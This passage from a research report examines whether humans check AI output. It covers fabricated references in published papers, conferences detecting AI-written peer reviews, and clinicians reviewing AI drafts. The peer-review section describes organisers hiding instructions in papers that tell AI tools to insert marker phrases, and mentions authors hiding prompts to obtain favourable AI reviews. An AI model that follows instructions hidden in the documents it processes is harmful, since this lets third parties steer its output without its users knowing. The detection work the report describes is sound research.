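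All 31 had agreed to write a disclosure, so the trial can't show whether a form would persuade authors who now disclose nothing. But it suggests that vague instructions are part of the reason existing statements give so little detail.

### Fabricated references in published papers

Missing disclosures don't show whether authors checked the text. Fabricated references are better evidence, and since early 2026 several groups have searched for them in accepted and published papers.

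Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Software compared citation titles with databases and flagged 2,950 papers, and the researchers checked the flagged citations by hand. They counted a citation as fabricated if they could find no such work, or if at least two details, such as the title and the authors, matched no reliable source. Only 295 of the flagged papers, or 10%, contained a fabricated citation. Among papers with a single flagged citation, the share was about 5%, because most flags came from scanning errors or small differences in a title.

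*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, also found that most suspicious references were ordinary mistakes. After manual checks, it identified 30 fabricated references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026, most of them in the proceedings of one conference, SIGCSE TS 2026.

GPTZero, which sells AI detection tools, scanned most of the papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Its staff confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, each of which had passed three to five expert reviewers, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding many fabrications, but it published the list, so others can check each one. *False citing*, in Korea JoongAng Daily, reports that Cho Kyung-hyun, a well-known AI researcher at New York University, apologised after fabricated references were found in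 a NeurIPS paper he had co-authored.

A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University published the largest direct count of papers with fabricated references in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the rates by year. In November, the team published a second audit of about 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computer science.

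| Papers examined | Share with a fabricated reference | Who or what confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Three language technology conferences, 2024 (7,236 papers) | 0.28% | Researchers, by hand |
| The same conferences, 2025 (10,606 papers) | 2.59% | Researchers, by hand |
| NeurIPS 2025 (4,841 papers) | 1.1% | GPTZero's staff |
| SIGCSE TS 2026 | 2.3% | Researchers, by hand |
| Biomedical papers, 2023 | 1 in 2,828 (0.04%) | Software, including AI |
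| Biomedical papers, 2025 | 1 in 458 (0.22%) | Software, including AI |
| Biomedical papers, first seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 (0.36%) | Software, including AI |
| Science, engineering and computing, first three months of 2026 | 1 in 435 (0.23%) | Not stated in the newspaper's report |

The conferences have higher rates of fabricated references than the biomedical journals, but the audits used different methods. HealthDay reports that the Columbia team checked only the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number, which identifies a paper in the main index of medical research. The team excluded the other 23%, so it did not count any invented references that lacked a number. Practical Neurology notes that the team estimated how often its fabrication labels were right, but not how many fabrications it missed.

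### A much larger estimate

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references, first in scholarly databases and then on Google Scholar. The share of titles that couldn't be found, because of typing errors or obscure sources, was stable until late 2022, and the researchers attributed any rise above that level to AI. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. It was 0.39% on arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, and 1.91% on SSRN, a similar site used mainly by social scientists and lawyers. Extending the trend to December, they estimated 146,932 fabricated references in 2025 across four archives.

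For PubMed Central alone, Zhao and colleagues estimated 8,140 references to nonexistent works in August 2025. The Columbia team found 4,046 in more than three years of papers from part of the same archive. Much of the difference probably comes from references without PubMed numbers, which only Zhao and colleagues examined. Their method could also overcount if authors began citing more obscure real sources after 2022. They argue that their figure is more likely too low, because they allowed for spelling and formatting irregularities and tested only whether the cited title existed.

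Fabricated references can also spread from paper to paper. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that don't exist but appear in other papers' reference lists. An author who looked up a title there might find it listed and check no further. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors can also pick up false entries from reference managers, and they advise against penalising people immediately. An author who picks up a false reference in these ways may never have used AI, but could not have read the cited paper.

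### What journals catch

Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there after authors had revised the papers and editors and referees had read them. Journals with the highest citation impact removed a noticeably larger share and those with the lowest removed a smaller one, but across the wide middle range citation impact made no consistent difference.

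Few of the papers with invented references had lists that were half false, and many had only one or two false entries among dozens of real ones. Zhao and colleagues think that authors accept a chatbot's suggestions without checking all of them. On arXiv, these papers' senior authors had published 62.1% fewer earlier papers than senior authors on comparable papers without invented references, and smaller teams had higher rates of the problem. A researcher working alone has no co-author to notice a strange reference, but may also use AI more, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Lists of lawyers caught citing invented cases can't support this kind of finding because they have no comparison group.

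### Rejection and suspension

ICLR, another major AI conference, required authors to disclose AI use in submissions to its 2026 conference. A paper that used AI extensively without disclosing it faced desk rejection, meaning refusal without a full review. A separate rule barred authors from making false claims, whether or not they used AI. ICLR treated hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics, which could also lead to desk rejection. Reviewers faced similar rules.

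The accuracy rule is much easier to enforce than the disclosure rule. Rejecting a paper for undisclosed AI use requires establishing that a machine wrote it, and detectors make mistakes. ICLR used detectors only to choose papers for a closer look, and acted only when one of the senior researchers overseeing the reviews found concrete evidence. A reference that doesn't exist is concrete evidence regardless of who or what wrote the text.

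arXiv threatens longer penalties. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an AI's output. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, points out that he did so in a thread on X and not on a formal arXiv page. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include hallucinated references and a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes to a summary. Dietterich argued that after such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper". Following the ban, authors would need acceptance at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting anything further.

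arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder version to the CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, and only in some cases must they first submit peer-reviewed work, typically three papers. He called the policy enforcement of existing standards, not a new rule. All co-authors normally share responsibility if they agreed to be listed, but arXiv would not suspend a collaboration of thousands because one member posted a bad paper.

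arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through readers' complaints. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but warned that it might be impossible to police at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Zhao and colleagues' data support the warning. Before the ban, arXiv's moderators rejected papers with fabricated references at a higher rate than others, but an estimated 78.8% of the false references still got through. Moderators were not there to audit reference lists, and they have less time to do so now. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports that arXiv received 40,363 manuscripts in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier.

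Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each author to two submissions a month. Moderators were struggling to keep up (Gault, 2026), which Dietterich blames on a fairly small share of authors who submit many poor papers. The limit may reduce the moderators' workload, but it will probably do less about fabricated references, which appear in small numbers across many authors' papers.

The Columbia team recommends that journals build automated reference checks into their submission systems. Editors would then have a record of a check that they now have to take on trust. The automated checks would catch citations of works that do not exist, but not citations of real papers for claims that do not appear in them, which Zhao and colleagues believe are more common and harder to detect.

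## Do peer reviewers obey rules on AI use, and how are breaches found?

Journals and conferences rely on peer reviewers, researchers who read a paper before publication, to find mistakes its authors missed. In a court or a newsroom, a review rule requires a person to check text that a chatbot wrote. Peer review is itself a human check, so when a reviewer has a chatbot write the review, that check is lost. The editor still receives a report that looks like an expert's judgement, and the paper still counts as reviewed.

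Many organisations have responded by banning AI from reviewing. The US National Institutes of Health did so for its grant reviewers in 2023, as Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) note in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (an LLM is a large language model). A reviewer who reads every page still breaks such a ban by asking a chatbot to correct the report's grammar.

### Two policies at one conference

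The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major AI conference, let its 2026 reviewers choose between two rules on AI use, because its organisers had concluded that any single rule would alienate many of their volunteers. They had surveyed past reviewers in November 2025. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, report that about 40% of respondents strongly preferred to review under a complete ban on AI, and about 30% strongly preferred a policy that allowed some AI help. About half said that, as authors, they would insist on reviewers who did not use AI. Only 74 of the 500 people asked had answered, so these figures are rough.

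| What the reviewer does | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a search engine or spell-checker that happens to include AI | Allowed | Allowed |
| Gives the paper to an AI tool that protects its privacy, and asks what a concept means | Banned | Allowed |
| Asks AI to find related work | Banned | Allowed |
| Has AI polish a review the reviewer wrote | Banned | Allowed |
| Asks AI to summarise the paper | Banned | Banned |
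| Asks AI for strengths, weaknesses or questions, or for the whole review | Banned | Banned |

Under both policies, ICML expected reviewers to read the entire body of the paper and held them responsible for everything in their reviews. Authors could require that only Policy A reviewers see their paper. They also had to nominate one author of each paper as a reviewer, called a reciprocal reviewer. Anyone whose paper was restricted to Policy A reviewers had to be willing to review under that policy.

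The organisers applied Policy A, the ban, only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine. Anyone who broke it had therefore agreed to it beforehand, which is rarely as clear for the lawyers and journalists in earlier cases.

### Hidden text in the papers

Before sending papers out for review, the organisers added text to each PDF, hidden from human readers, instructing AI tools to include two particular phrases in any review they wrote. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. A person then read every flagged review to check that the reviewer was not simply pointing out the hidden text.

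*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that 506 people under Policy A submitted 795 reviews that showed AI use, about 1% of all the conference's reviews. The organisers deleted all 795. For 51 of these people, more than half of their reviews showed AI use, so the organisers deleted their other reviews too and removed them from the reviewer pool. The organisers also desk-rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the reciprocal reviewer for each had broken the ban.

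Those 497 papers belonged to 398 reviewers. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission, so they lost their reviews but no papers. The organisers first described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, then corrected this on 26 March.

Of the 506 reviewers caught, only 51 were caught in more than half of their reviews. The conference had about 17,000 reviewers and 80,000 reviews, or four to five reviews each. In tests before the submission deadline, most AI models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. A reviewer who pasted in five AI-written reviews would therefore have had about a 94% chance of being caught in at least three, if the misses were independent. Most of the other 455 probably used AI for only some of their reviews, or rewrote enough of the output to remove the phrases.

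### The odds of a false accusation

A list of 170,000 phrases contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs, so the chance that a given pair is the one drawn for a paper is about 7 in 100 billion. If a real review contained ten phrases from the list by coincidence, they would make 45 pairs, and the chance that one of those was the right pair would be only about 3 in a billion.

The chance of wrongly flagging a review adds up over thousands of reviews. The organisers calculated a one in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A. Statisticians call this the family-wise error rate because it covers a whole set of tests.

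Rao and colleagues, whose method ICML adapted, explain how to limit that rate without knowing anything about how people write. Suppose that the organisers draw one phrase at random for each review. Whenever a listed phrase turns up in a human-written review, the chance that it is the phrase drawn for that review is one divided by the length of the list. Adding up those chances over all reviews gives an upper limit:

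chance of any false flag ≤ listed phrases found in all the reviews ÷ phrases on the list

By the same reasoning, ICML's 0.0001 would correspond to about 1.4 million chance pairs of phrases in all Policy A reviews. Assuming 40,000 such reviews, that is about 36 pairs each, which is what nine listed phrases in a review would produce. A figure of this size is plausible if the list holds fairly ordinary academic phrases, but the organisers' post does not show their calculation.

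The Bonferroni correction, the usual adjustment for running many tests, divides the permitted error equally among the reviews. It could not have flagged any review in one test by Rao and colleagues, which used a list of 109,989 invented citations, each a random surname and year, and 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, which predates ChatGPT. With a permitted error of 5%, a review could be flagged only if it contained at most 0.05 × 109,989 ÷ 10,022, or 0.55, listed citations, but it had to contain at least one to be suspicious.

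Their own method sets a single limit on listed citations for all the reviews combined. Even with the permitted error cut to 1%, that limit was about 1,100, and the reviews contained only about 320. If a set of reviews exceeds its limit, the method excludes the reviews and phrases that cause the most coincidences, before anyone looks at which phrases were drawn.

Rao and colleagues then added 100 AI-written reviews that contained their assigned citations. The method found all 100 and flagged none of the 10,022 others. It did equally well with 28,028 reviews from 2024, but much worse with shorter lists. With 1,200 possible opening phrases and the same 1% limit, it found at most 6 of the 100 AI-written reviews, because it had to set aside so much to avoid false flags. ICML avoided this problem by drawing two phrases per paper, which gave it billions of combinations.

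The 795 flags are therefore very unlikely to include any chance matches. After the rejections, some of the reviewers also wrote to the organisers to accept responsibility.

### How many reviewers broke the ban?

The 795 reviews are a minimum. Agarwal and colleagues say that the method is not difficult to avoid, that it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period, and that it may catch only "the most egregious and careless uses". Some AI tools ignored the instruction, and the method would not have detected reviewers who used AI in other ways.

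The 1% also uses the wrong total, because the organisers acted only on reviews written under Policy A but divided by the reviews under both policies. Their post does not give the number under Policy A, so the table shows the rate for different assumed values of Policy A's share, based on a total of 80,000 reviews.

| Share of reviews under Policy A (assumed) | Reviews under Policy A | Share of them flagged |
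|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20,000 | 4.0% |
| 50% | 40,000 | 2.0% |
| 75% | 60,000 | 1.3% |

About half the authors in the 2025 survey would have demanded Policy A, which let only Policy A reviewers see their papers. If authors behaved as the survey suggested, at least half of the reviews were written under Policy A, and the method caught at most 2% of those reviews.

In an anonymous survey after reviewing had finished, 22.5% of respondents who had worked under Policy A said they had used an LLM anyway (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). By comparison, the 506 people caught were about 3% of all reviewers, or about 6% of those under Policy A if half of all reviewers worked under it.

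Only 1,486 people answered, about 9% of reviewers, and those who broke the rules may have been more or less willing to reply than others. The survey figure also includes breaches that didn't involve writing the review with AI. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a theorem broke Policy A, but probably wrote the review without it. The gap between the two figures is good evidence that hidden text misses most breaches of a complete ban, but weaker evidence about how many AI-written reviews it misses.

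Policy B did not solve the problem, and 36.5% of respondents under it reported at least one use that it explicitly banned. The organisers had expected that the main difficulty would be explaining which uses it allowed, and its limits are harder to remember than a complete ban. A reviewer may ask a chatbot to clarify a paper's argument but not to summarise it, and a long enough series of clarifying questions comes close to a summary.

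ICML also randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one policy or the other, a kind of experiment that nobody has run on court rules. Dudík reports that the policy had almost no effect on which papers the conference accepted, their scores or reviewers' confidence. Reviews under Policy B were 5.5% to 7% longer.

The result suggests that a conference loses little by allowing limited AI help, at least judging by its decisions. It does not show that AI-written reviews are harmless, because neither policy allowed them. Many reviewers also ignored the ban, and some of those allowed to use AI may not have done so. One group could also have missed more errors even though the average scores were equal.

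### ICLR acts only on bad reviews

ICLR let its 2026 reviewers use AI but required them to disclose it and take responsibility for the content of their reviews. A reviewer who had AI write a review from scratch could still break the conference's code of ethics by passing on the AI's false statements, or by giving the paper to a tool that did not keep it confidential. The organisers could then reject all of the reviewer's own submissions.

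ICLR publishes its reviews, so outsiders could examine them. After a researcher offered a bounty on social media for an analysis, Pangram Labs, whose detector flagged the American newspaper articles, did one. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, estimated that AI had written 15,899 reviews in full and had played some part in more than half of all the reviews.

The 21% figure estimates AI writing, not broken rules. Emi calls fully AI-generated reviews likely violations, but he does not report checking whether the reviewers disclosed their AI use or whether their criticisms were sound. Pangram sells AI detection, so it benefits from a high estimate.

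Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave papers higher scores. He takes this as evidence that reviewers were delegating their judgement, since using a chatbot only to improve the wording should not change the score. Rao and colleagues cite a similar pattern at ICLR 2024, where researchers classified at least 15.8% of reviews as AI-assisted. But reviewers who rely on AI might already be more generous or less expert. ICML's experiment avoids that problem by assigning the policy at random, but it did not test fully AI-written reviews, so it cannot settle the question.

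In November 2025, ICLR promised to penalise reviewers who had posted false claims or invented references, and to report on them publicly. Its organisers ran two detectors on all the reviews. They told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews for a group of papers, only about reviews that both detectors had labelled entirely AI-written. The area chairs were to treat the label as one sign of poor quality, like a very short review. The organisers did not want to punish reviewers who had used AI to help with writing but whose judgements were reasonable.

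ICLR's later account of the process covers 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers but does not give the number of reviewers penalised. ICLR says it will remove from its reviewer pool people whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for low-quality reviews. It desk-rejected 779 papers, but that figure covers every kind of procedural and content violation, including authors' invented references. So nobody outside the conference can tell how many of the estimated 15,899 reviews had any consequences for the reviewer.

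ICLR's approach is fairer to a careful reviewer who used AI, but it needs someone to judge each suspicious review. The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi quotes, points out that checking whether an AI review is any good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. Area chairs have little time for that. Mao (2026) describes in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* overseeing 16 papers, more than at any earlier conference, and working on them at weekends. ICLR's area chairs had extra work because someone had exploited a security flaw and released the names of many reviewers. The organisers froze the discussions and moved papers to new area chairs, who had to work out how each discussion would have ended.

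### What AI detectors can establish

AI detectors look for patterns of wording typical of AI. In Pangram's own tests, its detector rarely mistook human writing for AI. When Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, it labelled none of them fully AI-generated, but wrongly labelled about one in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI and one in 1,000 as lightly edited. Pangram claims a false-positive rate of one in 10,000 for documents in general.

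That last figure matches ICML's 0.0001, but Pangram's is the chance of error for each document, while ICML's is the chance of making even one false accusation at the whole conference. If Pangram's rate applied to 76,139 human-written reviews, there would be about eight false accusations, and the chance of none would be about one in 2,000.

An average error rate can also hide mistakes that fall repeatedly on the same people. Rao and colleagues point out that someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could be falsely accused over every review they write. Human writing also changes as people read more AI text and use AI to polish their own, so old reviews become a worse guide to what a person would write. Hidden phrases avoid both problems because the organisers choose them at random, whatever the reviewer's style.

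Detectors also struggle to distinguish a review that AI wrote from one that a person wrote and AI polished, which limits the rules a conference can enforce with them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledged that ICML could no longer use certain detection tools to find breaches of Policy B once the policy allowed polishing. They also acknowledged that parts of Policy B, such as the requirement to use a privacy-protecting tool, were not realistically enforceable.

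A detector with few false alarms can give a good estimate of how much AI text a large set of reviews contains, but its results are a poor basis for punishing an individual reviewer, especially where the rule allows some AI use.

### A ban at ten cancer journals

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used a detector this way. Its results are a rare record of AI use before and after a rule change. In late 2023, the AACR banned reviewers for its journals from using generative AI. Two of its staff, Evanko and Di Natale, examined 29,544 reviewer comments sent to ten of the journals between 2021 and 2024 (*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). The detector was Pangram's, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Price (2025), *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*.

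| Period | Reviewer comments flagged for AI text |
|---|---|
| January 2021 to September 2022, before ChatGPT | 4 of 12,908 (0.03%) |
| Before the ban, 2023 | 46 |
| October to December 2023, after the ban | 34 |
| 2024 | 348 of 7,211 (4.8%), or about 87 a quarter |

The four comments flagged before ChatGPT are presumably false alarms. At that rate, about two of the 348 flagged in 2024 would be false alarms. The detector couldn't distinguish text written entirely by AI from text translated or edited with it, but this matters less for AACR than for ICLR because AACR had prohibited reviewers from using AI at all.

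Evanko and Di Natale describe the drop after the ban as more than 50%, but their own counts, 46 and 34, give a fall of about 26%. Counts this small would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in five. The ban may have had a larger effect than the counts suggest, since AI use had been rising and the count would probably have passed 46 without it. The growth soon resumed, and by 2024 the journals were receiving about two and a half times as many flagged comments each quarter as just after the ban.

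The ban did not stop AI use, but the figures can't show how fast it would have grown otherwise because they include no comparison group of journals without a ban.

Many authors also broke AACR's rule that they disclose AI use. Price quotes *Nature*'s report that fewer than 25% disclosed it. Researchers who searched published papers found far lower disclosure rates.

In the AACR data, reviewer comments that contained AI text tended to receive slightly lower ratings. This does not show that AI made the reviews worse, since reviewers who write poor reports may be more likely to use it.

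### Who pays for a breach?

ICML's heaviest penalty, rejecting a paper because of what one author did as a reviewer, also affected co-authors who had not broken the rule. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the organisers to go further and reject every paper on which the offending reviewer is an author, "regardless of the merit of the submission".

The argument for this is reciprocity. Every paper takes up several other researchers' time, and in return its authors nominate someone to review. If that person has a chatbot do the work, the authors have not contributed their share. A reviewer may also care more about letting down co-authors than about being removed from the reviewer pool, since many would be glad to stop reviewing.

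Co-authors, however, had little chance to prevent the breach. ICML requires reviewers to keep the papers they review confidential, so a colleague could not check a review before it was submitted. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues warned group leaders that abuse by one author could get all their papers rejected, and urged them to work closely with everyone who contributes. Working closely might help a professor catch a bad paper, but it would not let them see a student's reviews.

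The organisers also applied the penalty regardless of how well someone had reviewed, writing that they were "not making a judgment call" about the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions. Someone who read the paper closely and used AI to improve the English of their notes could lose a paper just like someone who read nothing. The organisers could defend this because both had agreed not to use AI, and because judging 795 reviews on their merits would have taken far longer. The result is evidence that reviewers broke their promise not to use AI, but it does not show how many of the 795 reviews came from people who had not read the paper.

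Enforcement also wasted the work of other reviewers, because some of the rejected papers had already received a full set of reviews. Papers that lost a flagged review might need a new reviewer at short notice.

Critics disagree about what went wrong. In a *Nature* report excerpted by Library Learning Space (2026), Marie Soulière, who heads editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, says the case shows a community "in need of clear guidance". That fits Policy B better than Policy A, which was very clear. In argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a blogger calls the detection effort a "sting operation" and argues that conferences have grown so large that their reviewing is already meaningless. On that view, adding rules makes reviewing more onerous and leads people to hand more of it to AI.

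NeurIPS also hid instructions in its papers in 2026. It lets reviewers use AI for background research but prohibits them from uploading papers to chatbots. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports objections from several reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito of the University of Surrey thought reviewers get too much blame because they are "the visible point of failure". Nihar Shah, who worked on the detection method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, defended hidden prompts as viable.

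Conferences forbid authors to hide instructions in their papers, because some have done so to get favourable AI reviews. When Auer found hidden text in the first of the eight NeurIPS papers he was reviewing, he assumed its authors had planted it and rejected the paper. He changed his mind only after finding the same in a second paper and reading other reviewers' posts about it. The organisers told reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise individual papers, but a reviewer who rejected one without asking would not have received that message.

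## Do clinicians check the AI drafts they must sign?

Hospitals give clinicians AI tools that draft replies to messages from patients in online portals, and AI scribes (or ambient scribes) that listen to consultations and draft visit notes. A clinician has to review each draft before it reaches the patient or the medical record. Because the hospital supplies the tool and knows that AI wrote the draft, clinicians have little reason to hide it. This makes checking easier to study in hospitals than in journals, where hidden AI use and unchecked AI output are hard to tell apart.

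### What the policies mean by review

Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, clinicians who use a scribe are "responsible and accountable for the accuracy" of what enters the record. HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches* (2026) reported the guidance's launch in March. Clinicians must check the notes every time, "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review", and correct mistakes before the text goes into the record. The guidance also suggests extra checks in some cases. For example, if the scribe has translated a consultation, someone who understands the language may need to confirm the translation.

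The guidance does not specify how long a meaningful review takes, or whether the clinician should compare the note with the transcript or rely on memory. It suggests ending letters with a statement that a scribe helped to write the letter and that the professional responsible has reviewed it. But a clinic could put this statement in a template that prints it on every letter, whether or not a clinician has read the letter.

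A separate document for managers, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, tells organisations to make sure users "review and approve" the output before anything else is done with it, and to keep auditing clinical documentation. But the guidance for professionals says that the recording and transcript could be deleted once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool. After that, an auditor can read the signed note but has no recording or transcript to check it against.

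When the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, introduced AI drafts for patient messages in 2024, it required clinicians to complete an online course first. They could start a reply from the draft or from a blank page, but had to review it before sending, and the software did not let them send a draft straight to the patient. This ensures that the text appears on the clinician's screen, but not that the clinician reads it.

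### Four planted errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of this kind of review, reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore-Washington area to review and edit 18 AI drafts replying to patients' messages. Four drafts contained planted errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

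For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors (65% to 75%) did not adequately deal with the problem, according to epocrates. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so the others who missed an error must have edited the draft but left the error in.

| What doctors did with each faulty draft | Doctors out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent it unedited | 7 to 9 | 35% to 45% |
| Edited it but did not adequately correct the error | 4 to 8 | 20% to 40% |
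| Total who missed the error | 13 to 15 | 65% to 75% |
| Corrected the error | 5 to 7 | 25% to 35% |

Some of the doctors in the second row may have noticed a problem but only partly fixed it. Others probably improved the wording without questioning the medical advice. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and only one doctor corrected all four.

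Afterwards, 15 of the doctors (75%) agreed that the drafts were safe to use. At least 14 of those 15 had just sent a message containing an error. If a hospital asked its doctors whether they were reviewing AI drafts properly, they would probably say yes and believe it.

The study was small, and the patients were fictitious. If 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true rate among similar doctors could plausibly be from about 43% to 82%. The doctors may have taken less care than usual because nobody could be harmed, or more care because researchers would see their answers. More than a fifth of the drafts contained a serious error, probably a much higher share than in practice. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so the real miss rate could be higher. The study gives good reason to doubt that a doctor's approval makes a draft safe, but it doesn't establish a miss rate for any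 particular hospital.

Doctors could catch two of the four errors by looking up the medicine's name and the vaccination advice. To catch the other two, they had to read the patient's message and work out what might be wrong before accepting the draft's explanation. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged the child with ketoacidosis.

### Answers that drift towards the draft

Doctors can also adopt a draft's judgement even when they overlook no factual mistakes. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) looked for this in 2023 with six radiation oncologists and 100 invented cancer patients, each with a question about a symptom. GPT-4 generated the cases, and an oncologist edited them for realism. The six doctors first answered the questions as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's draft answers until they considered them acceptable to send.

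The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The researchers sorted the content of every reply into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage a symptom at home. The content of the edited replies did not differ significantly from that of the drafts (p = 0.81) but did differ significantly from that of the doctors' own replies (p < 0.0001). The drafts contained more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies and were less likely to tell patients to come in.

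Agreement between doctors also rose. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, went from 0.10 for the unaided replies to 0.52 for the edited ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the doctors were adopting the model's assessment and not just using the model to phrase their own.

This does not necessarily mean the answers got worse. The doctors' unaided replies hardly agreed with each other (kappa 0.10), so they are a poor standard of correctness, and the researchers found much of the added material useful. They were more worried about a minority of the drafts. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctors judged that a draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one that it could cause death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the problem was.

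A policy that requires doctors to review AI drafts may assume that they form their own opinion and compare the draft with it. The oncologists were asked only to make each draft acceptable, and busy clinicians are likely to do the same. Many different replies are acceptable, so a doctor can honestly approve a draft that omits an appointment they would have offered if they had written the reply themselves.

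### What editing can show

Outside simulations, nobody plants errors in drafts to see whether clinicians catch them, so researchers often count edits instead. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports such a count from Groningen, where 100 clinicians in 14 specialties sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They started 529 of these (58%) from the AI draft, but in 302 of those, less than a tenth of the final wording matched the draft. The other 227, about a quarter of all replies, kept a substantial part of the draft, and in those a typical clinician kept 86% of its words.

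Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also used the system's logs to time the clinicians.

| Median time in seconds | Started from a blank page | Kept a substantial part of the draft |
|---|---|---|
| From last opening the message to starting the reply | 34 | 53 |
| From starting the reply to sending it | 88 | 74 |
| Total | 157 | 153 |

Clinicians who kept the draft spent 19 seconds longer before starting to reply. The typical draft in this group had 53 words, which takes about 13 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The extra time is what we would expect if clinicians read the draft once, and it leaves little time to look anything up. But clinicians chose when to use the draft and may have kept it mainly for simpler questions, so the times are only a rough guide.

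The researchers say their results imply safe use. Clinicians discarded most of the drafts, which is good evidence that they did not accept them indiscriminately. But data on edits and times cannot show whether the replies were right, and an unnoticed error would most likely have survived in the quarter of replies that followed the draft closely.

A clinician who sends a draft unedited may still have read it, since a correct reply needs no changes. In Biro's study, the unedited drafts were evidence of a failed review only because the researchers knew that each contained an error.

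Edits are equally weak evidence that a doctor checked the substance. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a simulation in which primary care doctors oversaw g-AMIE, an AI system that interviewed patients and proposed diagnoses and treatment plans. The doctors accepted the system's message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. They also often edited its notes, many times just to shorten them. Independent evaluators found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after the notes were edited, though some of the notes may already have been good enough.

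### Visit notes that AI scribes write

Doctors can check an AI scribe's note against their memory of the visit, an advantage they don't have when checking a reply to a stranger's message. That memory fades during the day. In a pilot at UC Davis Health in California, doctors who agreed to rate a sample of their drafts did so a median of 3.9 hours after the visit.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports that in a pilot in July and August 2024, 31 volunteer doctors produced 7,545 notes with an AI scribe and rated 356 of the drafts. They found no problem in 68% of the rated drafts. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they found an error that could seriously harm the patient if left uncorrected. One note wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed. Something important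 was missing from 18% of the drafts, and 11.5% contained something that nobody had said.

The scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words per note and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. If serious errors were as common in those 143 as in the rated sample, about eight went into patients' records with a serious error. The number would be close to zero if doctors had read every draft carefully and left only the good ones alone. The study does not show which estimate is closer because it did not match the editing figures with the error ratings, although the hospital says it is now looking into that.

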